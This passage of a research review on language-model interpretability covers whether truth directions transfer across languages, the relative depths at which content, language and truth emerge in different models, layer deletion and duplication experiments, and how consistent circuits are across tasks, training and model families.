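The artificial setting leaves out one of the three steps, because the answers were spelled the same in both languages and the models never had to turn "Buddhism" into "bouddhisme". *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests transfer between real languages by training an English model further on Persian text. When the researchers removed every mention of a fact's subject from the Persian text, they found very little transfer. The facts that did transfer were mostly general, and facts related to Persian culture transferred less often. The low transfer fits the explanation based on how easily a model can tell languages apart, since Persian uses a different script from English and shares almost no vocabulary with it.

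### Does a truth direction work in another language?

Models answer more truthfully in some languages than in others. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues translated TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, into four languages in *Truth Knows No Language* (2025). Six instruction-tuned models gave truthful answers 76.5% of the time on average in English, 72.2% in Spanish and 55.1% in Basque. These scores measure only the models' answers, not their internal representations.

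One could test the internal signal by fitting a truth direction to English statements and applying it to their translations at every layer. If the middle layers use a shared form, the direction should transfer best there. Few published tests of this kind seem to exist. Marks and Tegmark used statements about Spanish vocabulary, but the sentences themselves are in English ("The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'"). *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer by comparing the directions of probes for English and other languages in four Qwen and Gemma models, with one task about cities. But the angle between two directions is only indirect evidence of whether one would work in place of the other.

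Researchers have done more work on detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims in a model's answers. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) translates English test data into French, Bangla and Amharic and looks for signs of hallucination in the model's internal states. According to *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), that detector transfers well from English to all three languages. This suggests that the languages share some signal related to truth. However, the detector combines states from all the layers, so its success doesn't show at which depth the languages share the signal, or whether a single direction would be enough to detect it.

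A layer-by-layer test would also need a probe fitted in the second language as a control. Suppose an English truth direction has an AUROC of 0.95 on English statements. Its result on French statements could mean different things:

| AUROC of the English direction on French | AUROC of a French direction on French | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.95 | One direction works for both languages |
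| 0.60 | 0.95 | Truth is readable in French, but along a different direction |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | Truth is barely readable in French along any single direction, perhaps because the model doesn't know the facts |

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), a study of grammar, shows how much this control can matter. For each of 17 languages, it trains a probe on the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, then tests that probe on the other languages. Probes transferred less well between more distant languages (correlation −0.66). But the probes for four languages did no better than chance even on the language they were trained on. Without those four languages, the correlation weakened to −0.47, and distance explained half as much of the variation.

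## Do the same depths hold in other models?

If transformers share a layout, a result from one model should appear at about the same relative depth in another. The table lists reported depths for the English default, the content and target language of a translation, and the truth of statements about facts and numbers. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), the source of the last row, tested how six models decide whether one number is greater than another.

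| Result | Model | Method | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English default | Llama-3.1-8B; Gemma-3-4B; Qwen3.5-9B | Patching, whole texts | 0.41; 0.47; 0.56 | Qian and Scherrer |
| English ahead of Chinese | Llama-2-70B | Logit lens | 0.51–0.88 | Wendler and colleagues |
| Content | Llama-3.1-8B; Gemma-3-4B; Qwen3.5-9B | Patching, whole texts | 0.44; 0.50; 0.59 | Qian and Scherrer |
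| Content | Llama-2-7B | Patching, single words | 0.53 | Dumas and colleagues |
| Target language | Llama-3.1-8B; Gemma-3-4B; Qwen3.5-9B | Patching, whole texts | 0.75; 0.71; 0.88 | Qian and Scherrer |
| Target language | Llama-2-7B | Patching, single words | 0.38 | Dumas and colleagues |
| Factual truth | Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe, affirmative statements about cities | From 0.13 | Poulis and colleagues |
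| Factual truth | 14 models up to about 3B | Best layer for a single direction | 0.36–0.63 | *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* |
| Arithmetic truth | Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe, sums | Between 0.38 and 0.78 | Poulis and colleagues |
| Arithmetic truth | Llama-3.3-70B; Llama-3.2-11B; Gemma-2-9B; Qwen3-VL-8B | First layer with an AUROC of 0.90 | 0.26; 0.44; 0.48; 0.50 | Bae |
| Arithmetic truth | Llama-3-8B; Gemma-2-9B; four Qwen models | Main directions of variation, number comparisons | 0.41; 0.43; 0.61–0.67 | Bhardia and colleagues |

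These figures mix first layers, best layers and layers where a patch takes effect, so averaging them would make little sense. Some still agree quite well. The depth of the switch to English varies by only 0.15 across three models, and two separate tests place arithmetic truth a little before the halfway point in Gemma-2-9B. But within Llama-3.1-8B, the depth for truth depends heavily on the kind of statement, so the task can matter more than the model. Qwen's figure is the deepest in every row that lists several families separately.

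### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of research models. The models they tested had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, which suggests that not every layer has its own indispensable job. Models with more layers were more robust. In the middle of the stack, swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one.

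Most of the damage came from changes to the first and last layers. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia but did little damage in GPT-2. In an earlier deletion test, Belrose and colleagues also found that only the first layer was crucial. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works more like an extension of the embedding than an ordinary layer.

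These averages could hide specialized layers in the middle. If a layer were essential for only 5% of next-token predictions, such as those that require a particular fact, a model without it could still get the other 95% right.

From these and other measurements, the researchers propose four stages:

1. In the first layers, the model combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
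2. Up to about the middle, it builds up features of the text. Probes become more accurate, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
3. From about halfway, it converts these features into predictions. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at a relative depth of about 0.85.
4. In the last few layers, it adjusts the final probabilities. Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens now outnumber those that raise it.

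This sequence fits the findings that content and truth tend to become available by the middle layers and that many target languages take effect late. But the proposal draws partly on earlier studies of translation and truth, so the fit isn't independent confirmation. Lad and colleagues also warn that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that some kinds of token may go through them differently.

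### Running layers twice

David Noel Ng, who publishes informal experiments on a personal blog, tested the layout by repeating layers instead of deleting them. In mid-2024, Ng made Qwen2-72B run a block of seven middle layers twice, without changing any weights, and the resulting model took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Ng chose the block using hard maths questions and a test of emotional intelligence. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng asked whether the result was specific to that model. A follow-up post, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (2026), reports that repeating middle layers also works in other models, but repeating early or late layers breaks them.

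Ng's explanation is that middle layers take in and produce similar kinds of states, so a state can pass through them again. An early layer works on input close to raw tokens and can't usefully process its own output.

Other results are less clear. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, often improved performance by repeating the attention part of the initial layers once or twice. This may have worked in early layers because they repeated only attention. The developer of *Qwen3.8 27B RYS GGUF*, a modified model, repeated layers 16 to 19 and gained 12 percentage points on a small reasoning test. On a larger test with 1,006 cases, the modified model gained 36 correct answers and lost 30, a difference that chance would often produce.

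The follow-up post also compares sentences on eight topics in eight languages. In all four models tested, the middle layers represented translations of a sentence more similarly than sentences on different topics in the same language. Ng estimates that each model needs about 15 layers at the end to convert meaning back into words, whatever its total number of layers. If so, relative depth would be misleading for this stage:

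> start of the last stage = (number of layers − 15) / number of layers

If the stage takes up the last 15 layers of each model, it would begin 58% of the way through the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B and 84% of the way through the 92-layer GLM-4.7. The figure of 15 is rough, since Ng places the start of this stage at about layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B, which leaves 19 layers.

### The geometry of layers

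*J-space, open models* (2026), another informal project, by Elie Bakouch, compares layers between models using the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the lens gives one direction per word that makes the model more likely to say that word. Bakouch took 4,096 common words and, for each layer, made a table of how strongly each word's direction aligns with every other word's. The similarity between two layers is the cosine similarity of their tables.

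Models don't share coordinates, so their directions can't be compared number by number. The tables avoid this problem because rotating all of a layer's directions together leaves its table unchanged. A high score means that words with similar directions in one model tend to have similar directions in the other. Two separate measurements of the same model scored about 0.997, while different models at matching relative depths scored about 0.5 to 0.7. These scores indicate that the models share some geometry. They would show that the models share it at the same depths only if layers at different depths scored clearly lower.

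Within a model, the scores divided the layers into an early block, a long middle block and a short late block. Bakouch also measured how far a small change to a state affects later positions. In all six models tested, the effect on the next position, compared with the effect on the current one, dropped sharply at a relative depth of about 0.6 to 0.7. Some decline is inevitable, because changes near the last layer have fewer attention layers left to carry them to other positions. But this doesn't explain why the decline is so abrupt or why it comes at similar depths.

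Bakouch isn't an expert in the field and let an AI model design and run most of the experiments. In an early result, changes to a middle layer seemed to keep 56% of their influence between 12 and 96 tokens later, but this fell to 26% in one model when the text samples were longer. The sharp drop between the middle and late layers remained in the longer samples.

Anthropic's original study found a similar order in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, then words for the concepts involved, and then the predicted next token in the last few layers. For example, when a prompt told the model to count to five and introspect deeply, words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked high in the middle layers while it counted, and the next number ranked high in the final layers.

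### Do circuits stay the same?

Models can share a layout without using the same components. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points in training. In one task, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Individual attention heads sometimes stopped performing their function and others began performing it, but the overall method stayed much the same during training and across model sizes.

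Finding the same kind of component in two models doesn't show that it has the same effect in both. Copy suppression heads, for example, lower the probability of words that have already appeared. In the circuit that researchers first described for this task, these heads made the right name less likely, but in Pythia they helped by making the wrong name less likely.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They used two fast approximations of activation patching on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they kept the 10% of attention heads and MLPs with the highest scores. Under the first method, edge attribution patching, the components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 89% of each example's circuit. So the circuits were consistent within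 a task, but they were hardly specific to it:

> specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

Removing a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by an average of 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits when the circuits were found with edge attribution patching, and 5.4 points more with relevance patching. The circuits shared most of their components, especially MLPs. When the researchers used individual neurons instead, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

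The circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while edge attribution patching's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Edge attribution patching also found more components in the early layers. A circuit's depth therefore depends partly on the method researchers use to find it. If most of a circuit consists of MLPs that matter for almost any task, their depths reflect the model more than the task.

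Tigges and colleagues used edge attribution patching too, so general-purpose components may account for some of the stability they found. But they also used path patching to check what individual heads did, which the overlap between circuits can't show.

### Several circuits for one job

Even a single task in a single model may not have one correct circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C", and has to produce "D". They used five sets of tokens, four ranging from rare to common and one mixed. They ran an automated search for circuits three times for each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

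The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences don't necessarily mean that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one set also helped with the others, and a core that most sets shared was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between rare and common tokens also worked. Even repeated searches with the same set gave different circuits.

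The researchers attribute this to redundancy. Suppose heads in layers 9 and 13 can each copy the token, and the search deletes components one at a time as long as the model still works. It will delete whichever head it tries first and have to keep the other. Two searches that try the heads in a different order would then report different depths for the same computation in the same model.

### Comparing numbers in three families

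Because of redundancy, two models with different circuits may still work the same way. The number-comparison experiment is more informative because it also examined the states before and after the important heads. All six models correctly answered at least 98% of questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?"

In the four Qwen models, one or two attention heads in a single layer seemed to produce the answer. When Bhardia and colleagues plotted the states along their two main directions of variation, true and false comparisons were mixed together before that layer and separate after it. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, true and false comparisons began to separate two and seven layers, respectively, before the most important head, so that head can't have been the original source of the separation.

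The researchers conclude that Qwen concentrates this computation in a few heads while the other families spread it out. Their patching scores support this only partly. The table shows how much of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs the two strongest heads each recovered:

| Model | Strongest head | Second strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 |
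| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 |

No head stands out in Gemma, but Llama's strongest head stands out more than Qwen2.5-7B's. The difference in when true and false comparisons separate is better evidence, but it is also imperfect because a plot of the two main directions can miss a signal that accounts for little of the variation. A linear probe might therefore find the answer earlier in Qwen.

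### Models learn how to use their depth

Two models with the same number of layers can still use them differently, because training determines how much the layers depend on one another. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. For two neighbouring layers, they compared what the second adds to the residual stream with and without the first:

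> dependence = |update with the first layer − update without it| / |update with the first layer|

Suppose each layer's update is a single number, and the second layer adds 3 after the first has run but only 1 if the first is skipped. The dependence is then 2/3, or about 0.67. For larger groups of layers, the measure subtracts everything attributable to smaller groups, leaving only what requires all the layers together.

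In Pythia-410M, the score for pairs of layers rose from 0.35 before training to 0.62 in the last version tested. For groups of six, it rose from 0.02 to 0.98. It increased in every model and for every group size, but not to the same level. Pythia-6.9B and Amber-7B both have 32 layers, yet their final scores for groups of six were 1.40 and 0.37. (The score can exceed 1 because the subtracted parts can point in different directions.)

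This result can be reconciled with how well models work without a middle layer, because the two studies ran different tests. Lad and colleagues removed one layer and looked mainly at whether the top prediction stayed the same. Kim and Lim removed what several layers produce only together and measured how well the model predicted text overall. Removing this joint part always did more damage than removing a random vector of the same length.

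Difficulty also affects how many of its layers a model needs. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on chains of family relations. In a short chain, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Under the logit lens, words for family relations became highly probable around two thirds of the way through every model, though not necessarily the right word. The exact depth was similar within each model family but differed between families. Qwen2.5 was again the latest, and Phi-4 was the earliest.

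In several larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found no such adjustment to difficulty, but it averaged over whole answers, whereas the family questions have one-word answers. If the adjustment is real, a depth measured on easy questions may be too shallow for hard ones, even in the same model.

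### How a search can create a universal depth

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for the layer where a single direction best distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. They report that the best layer lies at about 65 to 70% of a model's depth in five models from three families, and they call this "layer universality". But they tested only seven depths, from 0.60 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05:

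| Model | Selected depth |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.70 |

All five selections are among the three shallowest depths. If the search had picked depths at random, this would happen only about 1.4% of the time:

> (3/7)⁵ ≈ 0.014

So the shallow end of the range probably works better, but we would expect the same pattern if accuracy peaked at a depth of 0.45 and declined from there. A search starting at 0.60 would have missed most of the range of best depths that *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found for a related task.

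Llama-3.2-1B's best depth is particularly doubtful because it is the shallowest one available. Accuracy there was 44.7%, but the paper reports 53.2% at a depth of 0.75. The researchers chose each layer on a separate set of questions, so the chosen layer need not be the best on the final test, but a gap of 8.5 points suggests the choice was unreliable. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was 66.5% at 0.70 and 67.8% at 0.75, too close to identify a single best layer. Testing every layer and publishing the whole curve would avoid these problems.

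### What could carry over to another model?

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 2 of layer 4 to do the same job in another model. Trott proposes comparing circuits by what they do, when they form in training, where they are in the model, how they connect to other components, and how their weights are arranged.

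Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, each trained nine times from different random starting weights. The heads emerged at very similar points in training across the nine versions of a model, and somewhat earlier in larger models. These heads are a simple kind, and the study measured only where heads attend, not how they affect the output.

A claim about depth can generalize in several ways, which lead to different predictions. For example, content took effect at layer 17 of the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. For a 64-layer model, we might then predict:

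| What carries over | Prediction for the 64-layer model |
|---|---|
| Exact layer | Content takes effect at layer 17 |
| Relative depth | Content takes effect at layer 32 |
| Order of stages | Content takes effect after the switch to English and before the final choice of language |
| Kind of component | Attention heads bring the content to the last position |

The order of stages has the best support, since it recurs in three models whose relative depths differ, though it may change with the task, as it seems to for single words. Relative depth is a rough guide, but it differs enough between model families to mislead anyone choosing a single layer. The kind of component involved is less reliable than it might seem, since researchers disagree about whether Qwen recalls facts through attention or MLPs.

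Researchers need good evidence that they have identified a mechanism in one model before asking whether it carries over to others. A proposed acceptance test called triangulation requires that disabling the mechanism impairs the behaviour (necessity), that transferring its state transfers the behaviour (sufficiency), and that both effects persist when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't (invariance).

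The number-comparison heads in Qwen2.5-3B show what the third requirement adds. The same two heads in layer 24 were the strongest for numbers with two, four and eight digits, which is some evidence of invariance. But every question used the "greater than" sign, and the answer was "Yes" in every clean prompt and "No" in every corrupted one. The heads might represent "answer yes" rather than "the first number is greater". Questions with a "less than" sign would distinguish these possibilities, because the answer would be "No" whenever the first number is greater. Even a mechanism that met all three requirements in Qwen could be absent from Llama, so researchers would have to repeat the test in each model.

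### Taller models

Researchers have done little of this work on the largest models, and most of the models compared here have at most 14 billion parameters. Ng's experiments and Anthropic's study of Claude include larger models, but neither repeats the patching and probing that produced most of the depths in the first table.

In Llama-3.3-70B, one of the few exceptions, arithmetic truth passed Bae's threshold at about the same layer number as in the smaller models, which suggests that relative depth may be a poor guide for models with many layers. If early processing takes a roughly fixed number of layers, and Ng is right that the conversion to words does too, then models with more layers would mainly have more middle layers. That would conflict with Wolfram and Schein's view that the same sequence stretches evenly over more layers. Applying the same probes to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B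 and the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family would test this directly, since the two have very different numbers of layers.
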